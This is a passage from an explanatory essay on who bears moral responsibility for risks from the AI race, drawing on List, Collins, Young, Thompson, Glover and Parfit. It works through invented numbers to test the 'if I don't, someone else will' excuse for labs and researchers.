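The organisation can be responsible as well. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but a manslaughter prosecution of the company and its senior staff failed. List thinks holding a company itself responsible can fill such gaps in responsibility.

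However, a gap in responsibility doesn't make whatever caused the harm a suitable target for blame. List notes that a hurricane can do enormous damage for which neither it nor anyone else is responsible. To be responsible, an entity must be able to judge right and wrong, have the information it needs, and control what it does. A well-run lab can meet these conditions, but the AI field can't. List proposes that regulators allow powerful organisations to work in high-stakes settings only if the organisations' structures make them fit to be held responsible.

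### Duties to organise

Somebody may still have to do something about the field as a whole. Stephanie Collins, in *Precis of Group Duties*, explains why, using three kinds of group. A collective, such as a university, has a joint procedure for making decisions. The members of a coalition, such as liberals, have no such procedure, but they know that they share a goal and are disposed to work together toward it. Humankind has neither the procedure nor the shared goal, so it is a mere combination.

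By these definitions, each AI lab is a collective. The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are probably a coalition, and the field is a combination. Collins argues that only collectives can have duties as groups, because having a duty requires being able to make decisions. Strictly speaking, then, the AI field itself cannot have a duty to slow down.

But Collins thinks such statements imply duties for individuals. Each member should consider what the others are doing and act to promote the outcome. Sometimes this means helping to create a collective that can achieve the outcome directly. A pact between labs would be such a collective, so the people able to negotiate one may have a duty to try. This idea is weak in practice because people can easily claim to have done their part. For example, a chief executive could point to having signed an open letter, which is much easier than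 accepting inspections.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about harms that arise from the ordinary actions of large numbers of people. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) describes a common example, in which people who buy clothes do nothing morally wrong but are connected to the sweatshops where the clothes are made. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), Young argues that everyone who contributes to a process that causes such harms shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility concerns what people do next more than what they have already done, and they can meet it only by acting together.

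People can share responsibility unequally. Young suggested that people consider how much power they have over the process, how much they benefit from it, what interest they have in changing it, and how easily they can organise. A company that supplies most of the world's AI chips, for example, has far more power than a pension saver with a few AI shares.

Young contrasted this shared responsibility with liability, which picks out particular wrongdoers. In *Two forms of responsibility*, Beck (2020) agrees that structural injustice calls for a new idea of responsibility but rejects several of the assumptions behind Young's contrast. AI development is a good reason not to separate the two sharply. A chief executive could be to blame for releasing an unsafe model and also share responsibility for the race that made the release tempting. If the two were sharply separated, powerful people could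 admit to shared responsibility to avoid blame for which they might lose their jobs.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, suggests a more practical way to ensure that someone answers for harms to which many people contribute. Organisations could name overseers in advance and make them responsible for monitoring the organisation's structure and changing it when necessary. Evaluators inside some AI labs now do part of this job. A government could also make an official responsible for watching the race between labs and proposing changes if safety standards began to fall.

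### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says it will go on no matter who takes the job.

Many AI researchers are in a similar position, and what they say may be partly true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab drops 100 units of work on more capable models and its rivals replace 70 of them. The lab's choice still reduces the total by 30 units, so the lab would be wrong to say either that it had prevented all 100 or that stopping had made no difference.

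Stopping removes those 30 units of work but could still increase the danger, because the lab's rivals may be less careful. If each unit of their work is 50 per cent more dangerous, the 70 replacement units create as much danger as 105 of the lab's own, and stopping makes things slightly worse. A lab that uses this argument to justify continuing has to show that its rivals' work is at least 43 per cent more dangerous than its own (100/70 is about 1.43). With a replacement rate of 30 per cent, their work would have to be more than three times as dangerous.

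The calculation changes again if several labs can stop together. Suppose there are four labs, each doing 100 units of work. If only one stops, the others replace 70 of its units, so the total falls by 30, from 400 to 370. If all four stop and no newcomers replace them, the total falls by 400. The reductions each lab could achieve alone add up to only 4 × 30 = 120, so the other 280 units depend on the labs acting together.

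Derek Parfit discussed this kind of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. On this view, none of the four labs can excuse itself by pointing to the other three, especially if they have turned down a workable pact.

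Parfit still thought replaceability mattered. In another of his examples, four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. One of the four could leave and save ten other people single-handedly, and a fifth person is ready to fill the empty place. Leaving saves ten more people, because the miners will survive either way. Someone who claims a quarter of the credit for the miners might miss this and think that staying saves 25 lives while leaving saves only ten.

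The same reasoning applies to an AI researcher who could do useful safety work elsewhere. If someone equally good would take over the job at the lab, the researcher's departure would change little there, and the safety work would be a gain. "Someone else will do it" is therefore often a better argument for leaving than for staying. It supports staying only if the replacement would do the job more dangerously or would lack the researcher's influence at the lab.
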